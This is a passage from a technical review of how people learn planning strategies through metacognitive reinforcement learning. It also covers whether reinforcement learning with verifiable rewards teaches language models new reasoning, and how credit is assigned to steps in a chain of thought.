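The programme's main models apply reinforcement learning to the choice of clicks, an approach called metacognitive reinforcement learning. One model is a softmax policy over clicks and stopping. It scores each click by a weighted sum of features, such as how far ahead the clicked location is or whether it lies on a promising path, and adjusts the weights with REINFORCE after each round. Because clicks share features, a reward for checking one end point also makes checking the others more likely. The model can therefore learn a strategy gradually, without first using it in full.

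The main alternatives differ in what they learn. Like a critic, the Learned Value of Computation (LVOC) model estimates how much each click is worth. Strategy selection learns which of a fixed set of complete strategies earns the most reward, so it can't produce new ones. A habit model repeats the clicks the person has made most often, regardless of reward.

*How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reported an early comparison with only 39 participants. Of these, 25 played well from the start, nine played badly throughout, and five began badly but improved substantially. LVOC was the best-fitting model for those five, and strategy selection was the best-fitting model for the 25 who started well. People found the best strategy 54% of the time, but LVOC, when fitted to the same people, found it only 11.8% of the time.

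Later experiments favoured REINFORCE. *Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2021) tested 174 people on three kinds of web, with the largest amounts at the ends, near the start or spread evenly. Good strategies became more common on all three. REINFORCE had the best average fit, although it and LVOC each fitted 71 individuals best. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) fitted 86 models to data from 382 people, including data from a second experiment on how much people plan. REINFORCE models fitted best for 41% of people, and models without learning for 34%. Only 224 people (59%) changed their planning measurably.

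People may fail to learn for different reasons. On the web with the largest amounts at the ends, 11 of He and colleagues' 58 participants were still using one of the worst strategies in the last round. Nine of the 11 had started with a bad strategy and changed it once or never, so they had tried almost no alternatives that reward could strengthen. On the web with the largest amounts near the start, three people ended up with bad strategies, and their fitted learning rates were close to zero, as if reward had no effect on their planning. Three people are too few to establish this as a separate cause, and it is hard to tell from a fitted model whether someone ignores reward or doesn't explore.

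### A strategy people did not already know

Most adults have years of practice at planning, so a participant who starts checking end points may be recalling a familiar strategy rather than discovering a new one. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder) therefore used a web with an unusual best strategy. Exactly one branch began with a gain, and one of its two end points always held +50 and the other −50. Players lost 1 point for revealing a nearby location and 30 for revealing an end point. The best strategy was to click nearby locations until a gain appeared, reveal one end point on that branch, and then go there if it held +50 or to the other end point if it held −50.

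On the first of 120 rounds, 0.8% of the 349 participants used this strategy. By the last round only 28.6% did, although He and Lieder had told them what score the best strategy could achieve. REINFORCE models were the best fit for 61% of participants, the habit model for 39%, and strategy selection for fewer than 1%.

Some people improved suddenly. Of the 121 people the habit model fitted best, 21 revealed the entire web early, at great expense, and then adopted the best strategy. The habit model probably fitted them best only because they hardly changed afterwards. They seem to have worked out the rules of the web and derived a strategy from them, instead of waiting for chance variations to succeed.

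When fitted to people's clicks, all the models discovered the strategy more slowly than people did. In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) tried to close the gap by adding internal rewards for useful information, a penalty for effort that varies between people, and deliberate reasoning about when to stop. About 70% of participants were better described by a model with at least one of these additions, but none brought the models' rate of discovery significantly closer to people's.

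The experiment shows that people can discover a new combination of mental steps, but the steps themselves were familiar. Every participant could already compare numbers, check cheap information first and infer one hidden value from another. Kobayashi and colleagues' agent likewise learned new sequences of skills it already had.

### Judging a plan before carrying it out

The internal rewards in these models show how a thought might receive credit before the person acts. He and Lieder define the reward for a click as

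$$\mathrm{PR}=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{new plan}}\mid b']-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{old plan}}\mid b']$$

where $b'$ is what the person believes after the click and $R$ is the total the plan would collect. Suppose you intend to go left, expecting to break even, and a click reveals a $48 gain at the end of the upper path. You switch to that path, and the click earns an internal reward of 48 even though the spider hasn't moved. A click that doesn't change the plan earns nothing. In the 2023 comparison, 104 of the 224 learners showed substantial evidence of using such rewards and another 104 showed substantial evidence against it.

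*Learning planning strategies without feedback* (Srinivas, He and Lieder, 2023) tested whether people could learn to plan better when they usually didn't see their score. One group played 30 rounds and saw the score every time. The other played 120 rounds and saw it in only 30 of them. Both groups ended up planning about equally well, with average expected scores of 30.3 and 32.0. Early on, people improved even after rounds without a score. Models in which people evaluate their own plans, using the values they have revealed, best described 83% of the 120-round group.

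But that group had four times as many rounds to practise in, and later in the experiment people improved only after rounds with a score. Self-evaluation was also unusually easy because players could add up the revealed amounts along a path, which someone planning a career cannot do.

In machine learning, reward usually depends on the state of the world and the agent's actions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that in a brain it can also depend directly on what a person is imagining or planning, though this remains a conjecture. A thought would then earn reward itself, unlike the thought actions in Hanna and Corrado's model, which always earn zero.

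Byrnes bases the argument on an experiment with rats that had learned to associate a lever with an unpleasantly salty squirt of water. After a treatment made them crave salt for the first time, they approached the lever before tasting salt in their new state. A value learned only from past rewards would still have been negative. A planner could work out that the lever was now worth approaching if it could check the true reward for any imagined situation, as the game-playing program AlphaZero can. Byrnes doubts that the cortex can do this, because reward in the brain depends on factors such as hormones and pain receptors. In his account, the thought of salt triggers a reward that reflects what the body needs now.

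If Byrnes is right, a brain could strengthen a plan without carrying it out. A person considering a ten-step plan could get the first feedback by imagining the steps. The person would still have to explore, since the plan has to come to mind first, but trying ideas in imagination is usually quicker and safer than trying them in the world. The planning experiments don't test this conjecture, because an ordinary learned estimate of future reward could also explain how people evaluated their plans. Imagined rewards can also be wrong, and if they are too low, they may keep a person from ever trying a plan that works, as a critic's underestimates can.

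## Experiments on whether language models learn reasoning they never sampled

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person. They can do this before and after reinforcement learning to see whether the model ever finds the answer. Since 2025, they have disagreed about what the results mean. Some think training only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, while others think it can teach the model to write solutions it could not write before.

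### Two ways to test for new reasoning

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy. At large $k$, the measure comes closer to coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of counting as solved when $k$ is 256.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and after training it solves them in 90% and 0.01%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 51%, because the trained model has only about a 2.5% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

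Pass@k measures whether a model reached the right answer but not how, and nobody knows exactly which solutions a large model's pretraining data contained. To control what a model learns beforehand, researchers train a small one from scratch on an artificial task, or teach an existing one a task with invented symbols. They then know which strategies for the task were in its training data.

### Evidence that training sharpens what is there

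Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME, a hard American competition. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming tasks and problems with images.

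In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@$k$ slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is low when the base model gives each word a high probability. The perplexity was low, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it comes from two problems and because small uncertainties multiply over a long answer. A particular 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about $10^{-79}$, so the base model would never write it, though it might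 express the same idea in other words.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared each trained model with its starting model and counted the problems that only the trained model solved (gains) and those that only the starting model solved (losses). The counts below come from a later version of the paper, which changed "May Not" in the original subtitle, *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin*, to "May or May Not".

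| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

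The first six models each got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at a mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 at other tasks. OLMo got 256. Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are due to luck. If a model solves a problem once in $n$ attempts on average, a sample of $n$ attempts contains a success only 63% of the time, so the problem can appear as a gain or a loss even when the model's success rate hasn't changed. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 23 losses and 16 gains but is unlikely to explain 175 losses and 48 gains.

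The losses seem to occur mostly on problems that the base model rarely solves. Coverage cannot fall on problems it never solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses with a simple model in which training settles on a wrong approach before sampling the rare right one.

### Evidence for new abilities

In the 2025 project ProRL, which produced the first two models in the table, Mingjie Liu and colleagues set out to show that longer training can achieve more. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before real exploration began. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. To keep it exploring over a long run, they used dynamic sampling, which filters out questions whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and periodically reset the reference copy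 that the model was penalized for drifting from. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training expands the range of solvable problems and keeps the trained model ahead.

Wu and colleagues' tests support this claim for a few tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, ProRL outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts they tested. On another hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored higher, at 40% compared with ProRL's 30%.

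*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, but losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains, so a net figure would hide them. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. Presumably the model solved some of these problems later in training, since a group of attempts that are all wrong gives no training signal.

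A model can learn to solve problems like these without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at single steps on problems it can already solve, and that this lets it complete long chains of steps. If the success rate of each step rises from 90% to 98%, a 200-step solution goes from succeeding less than once in a billion attempts to succeeding about 2% of the time, which would look like a new ability on a pass@k curve.

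In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it previously had only separately. But the model had been through ordinary pretraining, so it may have already seen plenty of examples of combining skills in general.

### What thousands of attempts can prove

With enough attempts, a model can get many short numerical answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound chain of thought. AIME 2024 had only seven such problems, and five of the six they could judge had one. A program that has to pass a set of tests is very hard to get right by guessing, and the base models caught up on programming problems too.

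Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that lucky answers matter much more than this. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, and they used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, which might approve a trained model's explanations more often because they are tidier, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

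They also show why rewarding only the answer can still improve the reasoning. As with partial sums and lucky guesses, correct reasoning has a higher average advantage than faulty reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often, even if most right answers come from faulty reasoning. If the model never samples correct reasoning, this difference can't reinforce it.

The choice of sampling budget is a problem for both sides. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the base model must catch up at some point. The important question is whether it does so within a realistic budget. But failing in all 1,024 attempts only shows, with 95% confidence, that a model's chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%, which doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem.

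A training run samples far more answers than a test that makes 1,024 attempts at each question. If a useful approach had a 0.03% chance of appearing in each answer to every question, it would be missing from all 1,024 attempts about 74% of the time. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which sampled 5.3 million answers, it would appear about 1,600 times even if training never made it more likely. An approach that seems absent in a test may therefore appear often enough during training for reward to reinforce it.

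### Choosing among strategies the model was taught

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the starting strategies directly. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. Some questions gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the operations and the result and asked for the starting number. Working forward through the operations or undoing them from the end can solve either kind of question, but working forward is better suited to finding the result and working backward to finding the starting number.

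They taught separate copies of the model to work forward, to work backward, or to do either at random, using questions with two to five operations. Then they trained each copy by reinforcement learning on questions with six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table shows accuracy on these harder questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Strategies taught | Find the result | Find the starting number |
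|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The copy that started with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to use the suitable one for each question, and then kept getting better at using them. The two copies that started with one strategy improved only on questions that suited it. Neither developed the other strategy, although doing so would have nearly doubled its overall accuracy.

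Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn to chain several small problems, with each answer feeding into the next. If the model had first seen examples with two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, although it could solve the problems separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result.

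The same process of selection may explain why reinforcement learning makes models backtrack and correct themselves more often, a change that drew wide attention in DeepSeek-R1. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model on questions of which 90% suited forward reasoning, it used forward reasoning in about 90% of its answers. A habit can become much more common just because it earns reward on the training questions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that Zichen Liu and colleagues had already found such "aha moments" in base models before any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues likewise found long, reflective solutions among a base model's 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems.

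In chess, researchers can track the probability a model gives to a single correct move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles only if every move was right. On easy puzzles, the reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that were already likely.

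Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before training. But a move with a 4% probability would still appear at least once in sixteen attempts about half the time, so the result is mostly evidence that training can make rare choices common. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

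### Shortcuts nobody taught the model

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that training can build something new. It uses a game of rewriting strings of letters. In one set of rules, $a$ can expand to $qs$, $q$ to $nd$ and $s$ to $iq$, and a contraction reverses an expansion. To reduce $ndiq$ to $a$, you contract $nd$ to $q$, then $iq$ to $s$, then $qs$ to $a$.

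They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of these steps, where each step was a single expansion or contraction. Then they gave the model long strings to reduce to a single letter within 256 tokens. They rewarded it if its steps were in the right format and ended at the right letter, without checking whether the steps obeyed the rules.

The model could solve the easiest problems within 256 tokens by doing one contraction at a time. The second level needed one more contraction than would fit, the third needed two more, and so on. These harder levels therefore required a shorter method. Training included the first three levels, and the test had 16 problems at each of five levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved ten problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning,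 the model needed only 16 attempts to solve problems at the fourth and fifth levels.

Since Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step in the trained model's solutions. They found two kinds of valid shortcut that were not in the training data. A macro combines consecutive contractions into one step, such as reducing $nds$ directly to $a$. A parallel contraction performs two unrelated contractions in one step, such as reducing $ndiq$ to $qs$.

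The shortcuts took a long time to appear. At first the model only got better at single contractions. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and had overtaken single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions increased later still. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers had also appeared in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts rather than finding them by luck each time.

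This timing may help explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies. Their runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, and their penalty for drifting from the original model had a coefficient 50 times as large (0.05 compared with 0.001). The models, tasks and batch sizes differ too much to compare step counts directly, but a string-game run of similar length might have ended before the first macros spread.

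A comparison with imitation shows what the reward contributed. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and learns to imitate the successful ones. This copy improved faster at first than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but then levelled off. It too tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. If $n$ of the $G$ answers to a question are right, and a certain pattern occurs in $k^+$ of the right answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones, the direction of the update on that pattern depends on

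$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one right answer and both wrong ones. The result is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the update discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce it, because that method trains only on the right answers.

The model learned macros and parallel contractions much more readily if contractions had often followed one another in its pretraining data. A control model, whose data had about the same overall share of contractions but fewer long runs of them, barely developed these shortcuts. The model therefore needed training on several contractions in a row, as well as exposure to each individual step.

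Each shortcut must have appeared by chance before reward could strengthen it. This could happen on first-level problems because the base model could already solve some of them, and a shortcut there leaves fewer steps in which to make a mistake. The model could then use the same shortcut on problems it had never solved. The base model may also have failed at the top levels partly because the task was unfamiliar, since its pretraining chains wandered at random and had no goal.

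### The same test in a larger model

A macro in the string game is a fixed piece of text that a model could memorize. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits, with different variable names in every problem. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and taught the model only to eliminate one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough to solve one gate at a time within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. These solutions contained only valid steps, and each used at least one macro.

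The table shows how often the trained model correctly used each simplification in circuits where it applied. The symbols ∧, ∨, ⊕ and ¬ stand for "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "not".

| Simplification | Needed during training | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
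| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three simplifications all remove a part of the circuit that has a constant value, such as $Y \oplus Y$, which is always false. The model also did this in a case that training had not required. It never used the last simplification, which works for a different reason.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included all four rules, so this experiment can't show that the idea was new to the model. But the last rule is standard textbook algebra, so if the model had only recognized the disguised gates and applied logic from its pretraining, you would expect it to use that rule too.

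### Which kind of "never"

A probability of exactly zero is an obstacle in these experiments. The ordinary solution to a hard string problem doesn't fit into 256 tokens, and reward couldn't change that, so the model learned a shorter solution that did fit. Abdulsalam and colleagues also sampled each token from only the five most likely, so a shortcut couldn't appear until each of its tokens was among the top five at its position. Updates on other problems could move those tokens into the top five through shared weights.

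Most of the dispute is about solutions with a positive but tiny probability, which the base model doesn't produce in any sample of practical size. The controlled experiments show that training can reach such solutions by strengthening parts that appear on easier problems and then combining them. This is compatible with the rule that reward affects a thought in proportion to its current probability, because the parts are much more likely than the whole. It also makes it less surprising that the model in *Select and Improve* failed to learn backward reasoning. A model that works forward can get forward questions right without ever writing a fragment of backward reasoning, so reward may have had nothing to build on.

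The network could also carry out some strategies that the question doesn't trigger. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, trained models on puzzles with several known solution methods and were able to read information about the strategy from the hidden states. They suggest using this information to direct exploration, but have not tried it in reinforcement learning.

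Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped a base model's answers by their hidden states and found five strategies that it would adopt reliably when told to. Without such instructions, it usually used only one strategy per problem. When every attempt in a group failed, more attempts with the best alternative strategy solved more problems than more attempts with the usual strategy or ordinary sampling, so the model's probabilities were a poor guide to what it could do on these problems.

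### Making an untried strategy reachable

The most direct remedy is to show the model a solution. Yue and colleagues found that a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Wu and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning from the same base model on the same mathematics problems. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

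Imitation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems to imitate, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5.

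The five starting models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training on the teacher's curriculum, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, plain reinforcement learning did better than the curriculum, raising pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% rather than 33.3%.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. The test conditions may have lowered its score, so part of the improvement could come from adapting to those conditions rather than from better reasoning.

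Another method is to name a strategy in the prompt, which requires no solutions. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had another language model suggest two techniques for each training problem, such as the Pythagorean theorem. The helper model did not have to solve the problem, and nobody checked its suggestions. If a suggestion raises the probability of sampling a solution from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average number of attempts needed to find one falls from 10,000 to 100.

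The model also has to learn to use the technique when the prompt doesn't suggest it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a term to the update that raises the probability of successful answers under the original prompt, without the suggestion. They also left the suggestion out half the time during training.

| Training | Attempts per question | Average accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
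| None | – | 40.2% | – |
| Ordinary | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| Ordinary | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| With named strategies | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 |

Training with suggestions did as well with eight attempts per question as ordinary training did with 32, using about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the computation. Randomly chosen suggestions worked better than the highest-ranked ones, apparently because variety mattered more than good advice. On one AIME problem, the decisive method was a formula for the area of a polygon. Ordinary training sampled it only once, while training with suggestions made it common.

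Cui and colleagues used strategies they found in the model itself. Their method makes a few attempts with each strategy and a few without guidance, then uses the remaining attempts where a mix of right and wrong answers is most likely. It solved 26% of the problems the model initially failed, compared with 17% for ordinary training. They also compared it with methods that rely on outside help, starting each from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

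| Source of guidance | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.9% |
| None (ordinary training) | 34.6% |
| Parts of an expert's solutions (BREAD) | 34.9% |
| An expert's full solutions (LUFFY) | 35.0% |
| Abstract hints (HINT) | 35.7% |
| The model's own strategies | 36.9% |

The differences are small, and ordinary training had so little effect here that it is a weak baseline. Average accuracy can also rise because a model finds new solutions or because it uses old ones more reliably, so the share of rescued problems is better evidence of wider exploration.

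Cui and colleagues found that during training, the model gradually adopted some strategies without being told to, but stopped responding to instructions to use others before it had adopted them. To prevent this, their method also rewards successful answers under the prompt that names the strategy, so the instruction keeps working while the model learns to use the strategy without it.

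## Experiments on which thoughts in a chain receive the credit

When a model gets an answer right, an outcome reward credits every token in the response equally, including idle remarks and mistakes the model later corrected.

### A right answer and a wrong one

Suppose a model writes two answers to 47 + 38 + 26. The right one is "Let me see. 47 + 38 = 85. 85 + 26 = 101. No, 111." The wrong one is "47 + 38 = 85. 85 + 26 = 101." If the group contains only these two answers, the group-relative advantage is +1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one.

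Calculating each step's credit requires the model's chance of success before and after that step. As in the first example, the chance is 45% when the question appears and 90% after the first partial sum. Assume that the model then makes the mistake one time in five, corrects it half the time, and otherwise finishes correctly. The last column shows each step's exact advantage, which is the change it makes to the chance of success.

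| Step | Credit in the right answer | Credit in the wrong answer | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me see" | +1 | – | 0 |
| "47 + 38 = 85" | +1 | −1 | +0.45 |
| "85 + 26 = 101" | +1 | −1 | −0.40 |
| "No, 111" | +1 | – | +0.50 |
| Stopping at 101 | – | −1 | −0.50 |

The idle remark gets as much credit as the correction that made the answer right. The useful partial sum gets no more credit than the mistake, because both appear once in each answer.

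### What averaging repairs

Over many answers, most of the misassigned credit averages out. Answers with partial sums succeed more often, so partial sums gain credit. Answers with the mistake are right only half the time, so the mistake loses credit on average, even though some rewarded answers contain it. If the remark is equally common in right and wrong answers, its credit averages zero.

Distinguishing a remark's effect from luck can take many answers, though. If eight answers in a group of sixteen contain the remark, luck alone will typically make the success rates of answers with and without it differ by about 25 percentage points. With 1,600 answers, again split evenly, the typical difference falls to 2.5 points. The problem is worse for agents that act over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a set-up in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per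 task, all of which would share one reward.

Uniform credit also makes many tokens redundant for training. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) reports that updates using as few as half the tokens, chosen so that the average update stays the same, give about the same accuracy as updates using all of them.

Averaging can't separate the effects of two thoughts that always occur together. Suppose the model writes "Let me see" when, and only when, it is about to write a partial sum. If answers with the remark succeed 90% of the time and the others 40%, no number of final rewards will show which of the two thoughts mattered. Even the exact calculation gives the remark the full +0.45, because the partial sum is certain to follow the remark and so doesn't change the expected reward any further. In a sense this is correct, since in this model the remark does lead to better answers. But if the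 model later starts writing the remark without the partial sum, the remark will still have a high probability even though it no longer helps.

Hidden circumstances can cause the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives an example in which an agent always sees the same text, takes one of two actions depending on a hidden coin toss, and always succeeds. The first action might work whatever the coin shows and the second only on tails, or the second might always work and the first only on heads. Both possibilities produce the same records, so we can't even tell from the records which action is better.

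### Crediting the parts or judging the whole

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes an old dispute over whether to reward the parts of a strategy or the whole. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, in which many small rules together decide what to do. In his approach, later called Michigan style, each rule earned its own credit. Rules that produced good outputs were rewarded and passed reward back to the rules that had activated them, a scheme called the bucket brigade. Parasitic rules could exploit this scheme by activating useful rules and collecting reward without contributing anything themselves.

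The rival Pittsburgh style scored a set of rules by its overall performance. Demski compares the Michigan style to a company that promotes its best employees, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who choose between companies.

An outcome reward is assigned to a whole chain of thought, much as the Pittsburgh style assigned one score to a whole set of rules. Step-level methods are closer to the Michigan style, and they can also have parasites, which are steps that receive credit without contributing to the result, such as a "Let me see" that always comes before a partial sum. Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of the bucket brigade, but it works only for computed steps, not for sampled thoughts.

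Ordinary group-relative training already gives some credit to parts of an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, the combined update treats that beginning as if its reward were the average for those answers. In their example, three of six answers share a beginning and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared beginning averages 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes it less likely even though the best answer starts with it.

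Once an answer diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens all receive that answer's reward, as usual. Sullivan and Koller found shared beginnings in 99.8% of groups of six, but a group counts even if only two answers share a single opening word, so this doesn't show that most of a long chain gets separate credit.

One group of researchers considers it a flaw that a beginning shared by three answers has three times the weight of one that occurs once. They correct this by dividing each beginning's weight by the number of answers that share it, which partly removes the usual link between how often a model tries something and how strongly the update changes it. In a toy task where the best path had heavily penalized neighbors, models ended up taking that path 0% to 40% of the time with ordinary training and 36% to 75% with the correction. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter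 model averaged 57.4% with the correction and 53.9% without it, in the better of two settings. A small Llama model gained little from the correction.

### Restarting from the middle

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimate the last column of the table directly. From the end of each reasoning step, they have the model finish the answer $K$ times, usually nine, and count the successes. The advantage of a step is the change in the success rate:

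$$\hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),\qquad \hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

Here $R(\eta_k)$ is the reward for the $k$-th continuation from $s$. With nine continuations, the estimate for the partial sum would typically be off by about 0.2 but right on average.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used these estimates in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that normally relies on a critic, and left everything else unchanged. They found that most reasoning steps barely affected the chance of success. They also tested PPO's usual critic by giving it five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic picked the best step about as often as chance would, even though the standard measure of a critic's quality looked good.

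Better credit assignment saved more time than the extra sampling took. With the new method, a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, although each step took up to five times as long. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. Using nine continuations was faster overall than using one or three. The method also reached higher final accuracy than PPO and than methods that give every token the same credit.

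Restarting a chain of thought is easy because the model only has to read the text so far. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database would also need its environment restored. Restarting doesn't reveal that the phrase "Let me see" gets undeserved credit, because the success rate jumps as soon as the model writes it.

To expose it, you have to remove the remark and keep the partial sum. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method, SPRO, that credits a step with how much the chance of success drops when the step is left out, and reports that SPRO made training 3.4 times as efficient as ordinary group-relative training. Another method, SCAR, uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the possible combinations of other steps. With 20 steps there are over a million combinations, so SCAR samples some of them. These methods can separate the remark from the partial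 sum, but they test the model on chains it might never write, where it may behave differently.

### Scoring each step

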